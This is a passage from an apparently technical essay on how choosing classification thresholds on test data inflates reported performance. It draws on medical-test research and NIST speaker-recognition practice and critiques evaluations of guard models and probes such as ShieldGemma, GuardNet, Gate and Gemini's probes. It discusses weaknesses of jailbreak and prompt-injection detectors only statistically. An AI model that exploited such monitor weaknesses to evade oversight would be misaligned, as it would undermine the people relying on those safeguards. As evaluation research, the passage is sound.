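| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.01% | 0.85% to 1.18% | 53% |

The average error is just under $1/n$, or about one prompt. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% target allows ten false positives, and the error adds about one more. A 0.1% target allows only one, so the same error makes the expected FPR about double the reported rate. The number of false positives the target allows is therefore a better guide than the size of the test set to how large this error is relative to the reported rate.

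As the sample grows, chance variation between samples soon matters more than the average error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the spread of this distribution shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, whereas the average error shrinks with the sample size itself. At 1,000 prompts, the average error is 0.1 percentage points and the standard deviation is 0.33.

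Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulate the effect of this spread in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 rows, with each row equally likely to belong to either class, and in each dataset chose the smallest threshold with an observed FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. This is consistent with the Beta distribution, which gives a 55% chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% when 25 of 500 harmless rows are above the threshold.

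They also tried choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, and again only about half met the limit. This is weak evidence against cross-validation, because the simulation had no model to train and the procedure averaged the observed FPR over the five folds at each threshold. When the folds are the same size, that average equals the FPR on all the harmless rows, so the procedure picks the same threshold as before.

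A small change corrects the average. Among $n$ harmless prompts, the developer can allow only as many false positives, $k$, as keep $(k+1)/(n+1)$ at or below the target. That means nine instead of ten with 1,000 prompts, and none instead of one with 100. This is the standard rule in conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold on calibration data so that a chosen share of new scores falls below it. But the rule controls only the average over many calibration samples. Ramos and colleagues give an example with 30 calibration scores and a target that allows 10% of new scores above the threshold. The chance that more than 15% fall above it is still about 0.15, and the chance that more than 20% do is about 0.04. A guarantee for the single threshold a developer deploys needs a larger margin and more examples.

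The exact formula for the expected FPR depends on where the threshold sits between the harmless scores in places $k$ and $k+1$, although any value in that gap gives the same reported FPR of $k/n$. If a developer sets the threshold just below the score in place $k$, the expected FPR is $k/(n+1)$, slightly less than the reported rate. The table is for a threshold at the lower end of the gap, which developers who want the highest recall have a reason to choose.

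The formula also assumes independent prompts and no tied scores. A thousand harmless prompts written from fifty templates carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so the true FPR will usually vary more than the table shows. Ties are common when a judge model gives whole-number scores. If the guard flags only scores strictly above the threshold, Tong and colleagues show that the same binomial sum still gives an upper limit on the chance of exceeding the target.

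If an evaluator reports "recall at 1% FPR" and sets the threshold using only the harmless prompts, the harmful prompts remain a fair test of recall at that threshold, and the error is in the stated FPR. Tong and colleagues' simulation used two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for the harmless class and 2 for the harmful class. For these distributions, recall at a true FPR of 1% is 37%. An evaluator who sets the threshold on 100 harmless examples, allowing one false positive, would report a recall of about 44% on average. With 1,000 examples, the average would be about 38%. A user who deploys the threshold from the 100 examples should expect 44% recall, but nearly twice the reported FPR. Raising the threshold until the true FPR is 1% would lower recall to 37%.

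### A threshold that maximises F1 or Youden's index

Developers who have no target often choose the threshold that maximizes a common measure of overall performance, such as F1 or Youden's index. Youden's index, which medical researchers use, is sensitivity (recall) plus specificity (the share of harmless cases that the test passes) minus one. This equals TPR minus FPR, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate.

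The table below shows an imaginary test with five harmful and five harmless prompts, sorted by score. Each row gives the result of flagging its prompt and every prompt above it.

| Score | Label | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Youden's index | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Harmful | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | Harmful | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | Harmless | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
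| 0.75 | Harmful | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | Harmful | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | Harmless | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.40 | Harmful | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | Harmless | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | Harmless | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | Harmless | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.67 |

In the row for 0.65, the classifier flags four of the five harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones. Youden's index is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and F1 is 8/(8 + 1 + 1) = 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 flags one more harmful prompt and one more harmless one. Youden's index stays at 0.6 because the true and false positive rates both rise by 0.2. F1 rises to 10/(10 + 2 + 0) = 0.83, so a developer who maximises F1 flags every prompt that scores 0.40 or higher.

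Both maxima occur at the score of a harmful prompt. This always happens when no scores tie, because lowering the threshold past a harmless prompt only adds a false positive. The chosen threshold is therefore just low enough to catch one more harmful prompt, and its exact value depends on how a few individual prompts happened to score. If the harmful prompt at 0.40 had scored 0.15 instead, the best F1 would be 0.80, at a threshold of 0.65, and the FPR on these ten prompts would be 20% instead of 40%.

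Luck alone can produce a high Youden's index when the threshold is chosen on the test data. A classifier that assigns scores at random has a true index of 0 at every threshold. Ranked by score, five harmful and five harmless prompts can appear in 252 orders, all equally likely. With the best threshold for each order, the index averages 0.31, and in 45 of the orders, or 18%, it reaches at least 0.6, the value in the table. The average falls to 0.12 with 50 prompts of each kind and to 0.04 with 500 of each.

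Another problem with F1 is that its maximum has a floor. The threshold in the last row of the table flags everything and still has an F1 of 0.67, so the optimal F1 on any test set that is half harmful is at least 0.67, even for a useless classifier. When a tenth of the prompts are harmful, the floor is 0.18. An optimal F1 of 0.75 could therefore be close to worthless on one test set and fairly good on another.

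### How large the error is in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because a blood test or questionnaire also gives a score that needs a cutoff. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated tests whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84% at the best cutoff. When a study chose its cutoff by maximising Youden's index on its own data, the estimates were around 90% with 40 patients and 86% with 200.

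The full text of the study, reprinted in Leeflang's *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* (2008), explains the mechanism with the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR. A small sample's curve lies above the true curve in some places and below it in others. Maximising Youden's index selects the point furthest above the diagonal, which is usually where the sample curve lies above the true one. The figures above are medians over 2,000 simulated studies in which half the patients had the disease, and single studies varied a lot. With 40 patients, the middle half of the sensitivity estimates ran from 80% to 95%, and about a quarter of the studies did not overstate sensitivity.

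The shape of the score distribution made little difference to the average error. A test with higher true accuracy had less room for overstatement, since sensitivity can't exceed 100%. The same should apply to a very accurate guard model, but only on test sets where its true accuracy is close to perfect.

Leeflang also looked for the effect in five systematic reviews that included both studies in which the cutoff was fixed in advance and studies in which it was chosen from the data. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, was 1.71 times as high in the studies with data-driven cutoffs (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). If sensitivity and specificity were both 84% with a fixed cutoff, this would raise them to about 87%. The result is in the same direction as in the simulations, but the interval is wide, and studies with data-driven cutoffs may differ in other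 ways, for example by being smaller or by testing newer methods.

The best measurement on real scores comes from Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The questionnaire gives each person a whole-number score, and a higher score suggests depression. The team pooled data from 100 studies and treated the 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, as the whole population. The cutoff with the highest Youden's index in this population was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. The team then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, chose the best cutoff in each sample, and compared its accuracy in that sample with the population figures.

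| Participants | Cases of depression, on average | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity overstated by | Youden's index overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The last column, the sum of the two before it, is the fairest summary. At 1,000 participants, about a third of the extra sensitivity came with a loss of specificity, so the gain was partly a trade-off and not all luck.

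When the team used a cutoff of 8 in every sample instead of searching for one, average sensitivity was within 0.8 points of the population value at every sample size, and average specificity was within 0.1. The samples were the same, so the search must have caused the inflation. Even the samples where the search selected 8 overstated sensitivity on average. That makes sense, because the search is more likely to select 8 in a sample where 8 happens to perform well.

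The cutoffs were unstable. With 100 participants, they ranged from 2 to 21, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17% of samples. With 1,000 participants, they ranged from 5 to 11, and the cutoff was 8 in 33% of samples. Researchers may mistake such differences for real ones. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants. The best cutoff differed from the standard one in 76% of the studies, and researchers in 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their population.

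Both medical studies compare the reported accuracy with the accuracy of the best cutoff in the population. Optimism is the gap between the reported accuracy and the chosen cutoff's accuracy on new data. The chosen cutoff's Youden's index in the population can't be higher than the best cutoff's and is usually lower, so the optimism in Youden's index is at least as large as the values in the last column of the table. For sensitivity alone, the optimism could be larger or smaller than the gap the studies measure, because a cutoff that is too low also catches more cases in new data.

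### Why the number of positives matters more than the total

The error in the depression study was almost entirely in sensitivity. Levis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases, and partly to the shape of the score distribution. In a sample of 100 people, 10 of whom have depression, each case accounts for 10 percentage points of sensitivity, while each person without depression accounts for only 1.1 points of specificity. If a slightly lower cutoff catches one more case and wrongly flags two more people, Youden's index rises by almost 8 points. The chosen cutoff therefore depends mainly on the scores of the few cases, and adding more people without depression does little to stabilize it.

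Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) give an example with the same pattern in *cutpointr*, a paper about software for choosing cutoffs. Their data cover 532 people, 36 of whom had attempted suicide, scored with a questionnaire on suicidal thoughts. They drew a bootstrap sample, which is a sample of the same size as the data drawn with replacement, chose a cutoff on it, and tested that cutoff on the people left out of the sample. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median sensitivity was 90.3% on the people used to choose the cutoff and 87.5% on those left out. The median specificity was 86.4% and 86.1%, respectively.

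Here the sum of sensitivity and specificity fell from 1.76 to 1.72 even though the cutoff was fairly stable, coming out the same in 777 of the 1,000 repetitions. The questionnaire scores in these data take only 12 different values, so there are few cutoffs to choose from. A guard that returns a finely graded probability offers many more.

Negatives can also be the scarce class. In Leeflang's simulations, when 10% of the patients had the disease, the median error was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity. When 90% had it, the median error was 2.2 points for sensitivity and 6.7 for specificity.

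So a test set of 10,000 prompts can still be small for a safety classifier. If 50 of them are harmful, each changes recall by two percentage points, and a threshold that maximises Youden's index will depend heavily on those 50. A threshold set to a target FPR depends instead on the harmless prompts, particularly the few with the highest scores. Leeflang's rule of thumb for medical studies is at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without it. That may be enough for a cutoff with a specificity of 84%, but with 100 harmless prompts and a target FPR of 1%, the expected FPR on new prompts is nearly twice the target.

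### Describing a ranking or predicting a result in use

A published "recall at 1% FPR" or "optimal F1" can describe how well the scores rank the test prompts, much as AUROC does, but with more weight on the part of the curve that matters. It can also be a claim that the classifier, once deployed, will catch the reported share of harmful prompts while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

Choosing the threshold on the test data is fine when the result only describes how well a guard's scores rank those prompts. A recall of 80% with 1% of the harmless prompts above the threshold is such a result, and it doesn't imply that anyone knew the threshold beforehand. But the developer of a deployed guard has to choose a threshold without the labels of future prompts. Results at a threshold chosen on the test data therefore overstate how well the guard would perform in use.

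The optimal F1 is an exact description only of the prompts in the test. It also overestimates the best F1 that the scores could achieve on all prompts from the source, as the random scorer and the simulated medical tests show. This inflation is less serious when comparing two classifiers on the same large test set, since it raises both results. It should cancel only partly, because a guard that gives only a few different scores has fewer possible thresholds than one with a fine scale, and so less opportunity to benefit from luck.

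Researchers in speaker recognition, where a system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, have long reported both kinds of result. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, discuss setting a threshold so that the system wrongly accepts 1% of recordings from other speakers. They note that this fixes the rate exactly only on the data used to choose the threshold. They also object that the method doesn't suit reporting on independent test data, because both the false-accept and false-reject rates could change there. This objection seems too strong, because an evaluator can apply the same threshold to the test data and report both rates, even if the false-accept rate turns out to be 1.3% instead of 1%.

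The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, avoids the problem by fixing the threshold before anyone sees the test labels. Its plan for the 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024), measures each system by a cost,

$$C(\theta) = P_{\text{miss}}(\theta) + \beta\, P_{\text{false alarm}}(\theta), \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \cdot \frac{1 - P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{target}}},$$

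where $\theta$ is the threshold, $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of true matches that the system rejects, and $P_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the FPR. The organisers choose the costs of the two errors and the assumed share of true matches, $P_{\text{target}}$. With equal costs and a share of 1%, $\beta$ is 99, so one extra point of FPR costs as much as 99 extra points of missed matches.

Each system must return a log-likelihood ratio, the log of how many times more probable the recording is if the target person is speaking than if not. If those scores are accurate, the best threshold is $\log \beta$, here 4.6, which follows from the costs alone. The actual cost is the cost at that threshold, and the minimum cost is the lowest cost that any threshold gives on the test data. NIST computes both and uses the actual cost, averaged over assumed shares of 1% and 0.5%, as its primary measure.

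Suppose a system misses 20% of true matches and has an FPR of 0.1% at its best threshold. Its minimum cost is 0.20 + 99 × 0.001 = 0.30. If all its scores are slightly too high, the fixed threshold of 4.6 accepts more recordings, and the system might miss 12% with an FPR of 0.5%. The actual cost is then 0.12 + 99 × 0.005 = 0.62, about twice the minimum. The AUROC is unchanged because the ranking of the recordings is the same.

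*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes software for these evaluations, explains that the minimum cost measures a system's potential to make good decisions, because the evaluator chooses the threshold knowing the labels. This is useful early in development, when a researcher wants to improve the ranking and will deal with the threshold later, and as a reference for judging the actual cost. The paper treats the minimum cost as a secondary criterion.

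In the 2021 evaluation, reporting only the minimum cost would have hidden a large gap between the actual and minimum costs on one task. Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, plot the two costs side by side for each team. On audio recordings, most of the top systems had an actual cost close to the minimum, even though the trials mixed languages and types of recording. On the task that combined sound and video, the gap remained large, and the organisers traced it mainly to the scores of the face recognition systems.

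Only part of the gap between the two costs is optimism from fitting the threshold to noise in the test data. The rest comes from scores that are too high or too low for the fixed threshold. The 2021 audio test had about 132,000 true matches and 5.9 million false ones. These came from only 182 speakers, so they were far from independent, but noise in the threshold probably contributed little, and the gap mostly reflects badly scaled scores. On a safety test set with a few dozen harmful prompts, noise could account for much more of the gap. To separate the two sources, an evaluator would need a second labelled sample from the same source as the first, and could then choose the threshold on one sample and measure the cost on the other.

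## How published evaluations of safety classifiers set their thresholds

Teams that evaluate safety classifiers follow no common rule like NIST's for setting thresholds. Some leave the threshold at 0.5, some choose it on separate data, and some search for the best value on the test set they report. Such a search can inflate a score by chance, but in several papers the bigger problem is that only some of the classifiers being compared have their thresholds tuned this way.

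### Optimal F1 for some models and ordinary F1 for others

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents guard models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its main results table is a clear example of searching for the best threshold for some models but not others. For models that return probabilities, *ShieldGemma* reports the optimal F1, using a threshold chosen with the test labels. WildGuard, also from 2024, returns only a label, so there is no threshold to choose and the paper reports its ordinary F1.

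The team writes that its 9-billion-parameter model beats WildGuard's F1 by 4.3%. That figure matches the average over two public benchmarks.

| Model | F1 on OpenAI Moderation | F1 on ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.758 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.522 |

WildGuard is ahead on ToxicChat, even though ShieldGemma uses its best threshold there. ShieldGemma's whole lead comes from the other benchmark, which has 1,680 texts. Chance in choosing the threshold can't explain a ten-point lead on that many texts. But ShieldGemma presumably gets a different threshold on each benchmark, while WildGuard uses the same decision rule on both, so some of the ten points may come from fitting the threshold to the benchmark. A developer who installs ShieldGemma with one threshold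 would lose that part of the lead.

The 0.254 in the last row is odd. It stands under the heading "Optimal F1", next to an AUPRC of 0.588, and the two values are incompatible. If a classifier's F1 never exceeds $f$, its precision at recall $R$ is at most

$$\frac{fR}{2R - f},$$

or 1 where recall is so low that this exceeds 1. For $f = 0.254$, the area under that curve is about 0.32, so a classifier with an AUPRC of 0.588 must have a much better F1 at some other threshold. The 0.254 therefore comes from a fixed threshold. The team took the baselines' results on public benchmarks from earlier papers, which probably explains the mix. Judged by F1, ShieldGemma 9B looks nearly three times as good as OpenAI's service on ToxicChat. Judged by AUPRC, the gap is 0.782 to 0.588.

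*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which covers a later classifier for images, applied optimal thresholds to its own model and to Gemma 3, the general model it was built on, but not to the other two rivals, LlavaGuard and GPT-4o mini. Without a threshold search, when ShieldGemma 2 simply answers "Yes" or "No", its F1 is 0.8% lower. That drop is smaller than its smallest lead over either of those rivals, which is 2.7 points for dangerous content (93.7% against 91.0% for GPT-4o mini), so the search didn't decide its ranking against them. The paper also reports an average AUPRC of 89.1%, 12.9 points above GPT-4o mini's, but the average F1 scores in its results table give the same figure and the same gap. The 89.1% therefore appears to be a mislabelled F1, which depends on the threshold, rather than a threshold-free result.

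Part of the 0.8% may be a real improvement that would carry over to new images, so it isn't an exact measure of the optimism. Some of it is probably luck, because each category has about 500 test images.

With its original instructions, LlavaGuard has an F1 of 80.3% for dangerous content, which is no better than flagging every image, since 67% of them are harmful.

### A search on 50 examples

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardNet* a far larger gain from a threshold search on far fewer examples. GuardNet averages the scores of three small neural networks to detect jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that an AI system reads). On the team's own benchmark of 50 synthetic examples, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increases F1 from 0.77 to 0.92.

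The team calls the 50 examples a feasibility probe and warns that tuning a threshold on the final test set leaks data and leads to overly optimistic estimates. They also ran what they call a blind evaluation on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 prompts. F1 there is 0.714, about 0.21 lower than on the 50 examples, and they interpret this difference as the drop in performance on unseen data.

But the 0.714 is also an optimal F1. GuardNet reaches it at a threshold of 0.80, which the team found by searching the blind set itself. GuardNet's operating threshold is 0.65, where F1 on these prompts can be no higher. The false positive rate is 53% at 0.80 and at least that high at 0.65. Half of the prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667, less than 0.05 below GuardNet's optimum.

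The comparison with rival models has a more serious fault. Neves and colleagues rank eight models by the highest F1 found in a threshold search, and three of them score 0.428, 0.137 and 0.000. A complete search can't return less than the floor of 0.667, so those three must have had a narrower search or none. Neves and colleagues describe the F1 of 0.000, which belongs to a detector called protectai-v2, as a complete failure to generalise. But the detector's AUROC is 0.600, so the score looks more like the result of a threshold set far too high for a weak classifier. GuardNet still separates the classes better, with an AUROC of 0.747, but that gap is much smaller than the gap in F1, which is 0.714 against 0.000.

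### A threshold at the lowest harmful score

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, look for mathematical guarantees about guard models to complement testing with attacks. They trained three classifiers on one dataset and set thresholds for them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples from another, ToxiGen. One threshold maximises Youden's index. The other, which they call pessimistic, is the lowest score among the 100 harmful examples, so the classifier misses none of them.

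The published precision, recall and accuracy correspond exactly to whole-number counts out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 (Youden) | 86 | 6 | 0.070 |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100 | 59 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (Youden) | 85 | 25 | 0.002 |
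| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100 | 83 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 100 | 3 | 0.003 |

The team reports results on the same 200 examples used to set the thresholds. The pessimistic threshold guarantees 100% recall on those examples by construction, so that figure is not evidence of how well the classifier works.

The Beta result for false positives also applies to misses, with harmful prompts in place of harmless ones and scores counted from the lowest up. With 100 harmful examples and none below the threshold, the miss rate on new examples from the same source follows a Beta(1, 100) distribution. Its mean is 1/101, or about 1%. The chance that it exceeds $x$ is $(1 - x)^{100}$, which equals 5% at $x = 0.0295$, so the miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

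The team's own data allow a rough check. They scored 10,000 harmful ToxiGen examples, which seem to include the 100, and found several below even the pessimistic thresholds. They present these as evidence of real weaknesses in the classifiers. The misses are real, but the team's method of setting the threshold would produce about a hundred of them in any classifier. There is only a 1% chance that the lowest score among the 10,000 falls within a random 100. The number of misses would be more informative than the lowest score. If Llama-3.1-8B misses far more than 3% of the 10,000, the 100 examples were unrepresentative, but if it misses about 1%, the threshold is working as expected.

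The error at the Youden threshold is harder to calculate. In Leeflang's simulated medical studies with 200 patients, sensitivity and specificity were each about two points too high, so BERT's 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity are probably a little too high as well.

The choice of threshold also affects one kind of guarantee in the paper. The team fits bell-shaped distributions to a classifier's internal representations of harmful prompts and calculates what share of them lies above the threshold. For BERT, this share is 55% at the Youden threshold and 100% at the pessimistic one. A single low-scoring example sets the pessimistic threshold, at which BERT flags 59 of the 100 harmless examples. The team's other method searches for a counterexample in a box drawn around the harmful representations. It finds one for every classifier at both thresholds, so that result doesn't depend on which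 of the two they use.

### Gate AI

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, criticise other evaluations of prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors for tuning thresholds to each dataset and not disclosing them. Both work for the company that develops Gate, the detector they test. They evaluate it on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 examples in total, using five-fold cross-validation and a single threshold across all benchmarks.

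Much of the procedure is careful. In each fold, Goehausen and Sousa set aside 15% of the training data for inner validation and choose the threshold with the highest F1 on it, without using the held-out fold. The five thresholds are 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. They describe this as tight clustering, but the values cover almost half the scale. F1 on the held-out folds, however, only ranges from 98.5% to 98.7%. Gate seems to give most examples a score near 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly affects F1.

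The headline result uses a different threshold, the one with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The paper gives two accounts of how it was chosen. According to section 2.6, the developers searched the out-of-fold predictions, the scores each example received while it was held out. They report results on these same scores. The abstract and the results section agree with this account. According to section 2.7, they chose the threshold on inner validation data that excluded the rows being scored.

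If the first account is right, the headline result is somewhat optimistic, by an amount that can be roughly estimated from the Beta result. The paper gives an F1 of 84.44% for a classifier that flags everything, which implies that 73% of the examples are attacks and about 3,260 are harmless. A 1% limit allows 32 false positives among the harmless examples, so the expected false positive rate on new prompts from the same sources is 33/3,261, or 1.01%. The true rate would be between roughly 0.7% and 1.3% in 90% of cases. The formula is only approximate because the five folds have five different models, but the difference between the two accounts matters little for the pooled result.

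Fitting the threshold on test data matters more when Gate is compared with individual detectors. If a detector has a published false positive rate on a benchmark, Gate's developers set Gate's threshold to match that rate on the same benchmark, then report Gate's F1 on the same rows. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates F1.

| Benchmark | Examples | Matched FPR | Gate's F1, headline threshold | Gate's F1, matched threshold | F1 of the rival matched |
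|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 125 | 0.0% | 80.2% | 91.9% | 88.0% |
| ILION-Bench | 400 | 7.9% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| deepset | 662 | 1.2% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 61.5% |

On BIPIA, matching turns a deficit of 7.8 points into a lead of 3.9. Matching sets the threshold on the test rows so that no harmless example scores above it. If this is the lowest such threshold, the expected false positive rate on new harmless examples is at least 1/125, or 0.8%, because at most 124 of BIPIA's 125 examples are harmless. If half are harmless, the expected rate is 1.6%.

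Most of the gain on BIPIA is probably real, in the sense that a lower threshold suits that benchmark better. But a gain of that kind comes from tuning the threshold to one dataset, which is the practice the paper is meant to avoid.

The choice of which comparisons to print also favours Gate. According to a note to the results table, the developers print a matched comparison only if the new threshold improves Gate's result, and they drop the line for any benchmark where every available match would lower it. This selection would inflate the matched results even if each threshold came from separate data.

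Goehausen and Sousa argue that their bootstrap intervals reduce the problem because they choose the threshold again in some of the resamples. This correctly widens the intervals but doesn't remove the bias, because each threshold is still chosen on the same rows used to score it. Gate's published ranks are safer because they use the single headline threshold.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

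Few papers report results for both a threshold chosen on the test set and one chosen on other data. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) does so for a guard that reviews each action an AI agent proposes and then executes it, asks the user first, or refuses. A threshold determines whether the guard executes or asks. The team searched for the value that minimized the sum of two error rates: how often the guard asks when it should execute, and how often it executes when it should ask.

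| Data that set the threshold | Threshold | Asks needlessly | Fails to ask | Sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,436 test records | 0.68 | 5.05% | 4.96% | 10.01% | 91.02% |
| A development set | 0.65 | 4.63% | 5.12% | 9.75% | 91.09% |

The two results are almost the same, with each error rate differing by no more than two or three records. The sum of the error rates is slightly lower in the second row, which shows that the rows come from different models. With a single model, the search on the test records would have selected 0.65. Chen and colleagues describe the second row as a separate rerun, for which they split the original training data. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the threshold, but it suggests that the effect is no larger than the difference between two training runs, as one would expect with about 550 records in one group and 490 in the other.

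A later experiment in the same paper compares the guards less fairly. The team retrained the guard without examples that describe the user's preferences, then tested it at 0.68, the threshold that suited the original guard on these test records, without searching for a new one. On records without such preferences, the retrained guard asks needlessly slightly more often than the original (5.2% against 4.1%) and fails to ask slightly less often (4.2% against 5.1%). A different threshold could produce or cancel this trade-off. On records with preferences, needless asking rises from 10.5% to 29.0% and failure to ask rises from 4.5% to 16.6%. Moving the threshold would lower one error only by raising the other, so the main finding holds.

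Thresholds can also be set on training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard that looks for prompts unlike those it has seen, uses thresholds that 90%, 95% or 99% of its training scores fall below. These thresholds don't use test data, so the test results are fair. The percentages are less reliable, because the model has already seen the prompts used to set the thresholds. A threshold that flags 5% of the training prompts will probably flag more than 5% of new ordinary prompts.

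A threshold set on separate data can meet its target false positive rate as long as nothing else changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that a probe on the language model Mistral-7B, with a target rate of 1%, averaged 1.01% over 1,000 random splits of the data. After an update to the language model, the same probe and threshold flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

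### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deliberately chose their thresholds on validation data that differ from the test data. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The validation data are short attack prompts and short harmless prompts unrelated to coding. The nine test sets include harmless coding prompts, conversations with several turns, jailbreaks, and prompts of up to about a million tokens. No prompt appears in more than one split.

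The threshold minimises a weighted error on the validation data, and the team reports the same kind of error on the test data. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The published totals match

$$\text{error} = \frac{50\,A + 5\,M + 2\,S}{57},$$

where $A$ is the average false positive rate over the test sets of ordinary prompts, $M$ the average share of attacks missed over the five attack sets, and $S$ the average false positive rate over the two sets of security questions. For the probe that the team selected for further experiments, $A$ is 0.97%, $M$ is 16.5% and $S$ is 9.1%, which gives 2.6%. The weights keep this figure low even though the probe misses 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an error of 2.04% when the team prompts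 it to act as a classifier.

The threshold is not fitted to the test data, so it does not bias the reported error downward. The error may even be higher than the probe could achieve with a threshold suited to the test prompts.

This method also reveals failures that fitting the threshold to the test data would hide. A classifier that flags nothing has $M = 100\%$ and no false alarms, so its error is 500/57, or 8.8%. No probe could have a higher error than that if its threshold were fitted to the test data. Two of the probes in the main results have errors of 21.9% and 38.1%. The second flags 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones, because its threshold was chosen on short prompts and doesn't work on long ones. Its optimal error would have been at most 8.8%, which looks mediocre but doesn't show that the probe would block most long prompts.

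The team also measured the benefit of choosing among random seeds, which set a probe's starting point in training. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with using the middle-ranked seed on validation error, this lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across probe types, though the median reduction was 0.3. The type of probe mattered more than the seed, as the best type had a test error of 2.5% with its middle-ranked seed, compared with 6.4% for a simple linear probe.

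These gains on the test data are real because the seed was chosen on the validation data. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. A team that reported the best test seed instead would repeat the error Roth measured, but would be picking from a hundred seeds rather than ten.

Kramár and colleagues did use the test data for one set of results, those for cascades. In a cascade, the probe decides clear cases and uncertain ones go to a language model, so two thresholds are needed. Kramár and colleagues first describe these as set on validation data, but later write that they swept over thresholds and plotted the results on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter. That defence is weak in general. Levis and colleagues also varied only one cutoff, and with 100 participants this inflated Youden's index by seven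 points. The inflation here depends on the size of the test sets and is probably much smaller. But Kramár and colleagues note that most of the cascades have overlapping error bars, so the lowest point on each curve is partly due to luck. The finding that a cascade beats both the probe alone and the language model alone is therefore less secure than the comparison between types of probe.

### When a threshold of 0.5 understates a model

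Evaluators who use a threshold of 0.5 without searching for the best one can understate performance rather than overstate it. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They used AUPRC for their main results, then tried a range of thresholds on three models. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. They conclude that the usual 0.5 may significantly understate the performance of such models. The threshold hardly affected the third model, a general model without safety fine-tuning.

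Some of this follows from the definition of F1, which equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged prompts plus the number of harmful prompts. Suppose that a guard's scores are accurate probabilities and it flags one more prompt, with a probability $p$ of being harmful. On average this adds $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if

$$\frac{2p}{1} > F_1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

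The threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1, so it is never more than 0.5. A guard with a best F1 of 0.8 should flag everything above 0.4. Gate's F1 of 98.7% implies a threshold of 0.49, close to the 0.5 that Goehausen and Sousa found.

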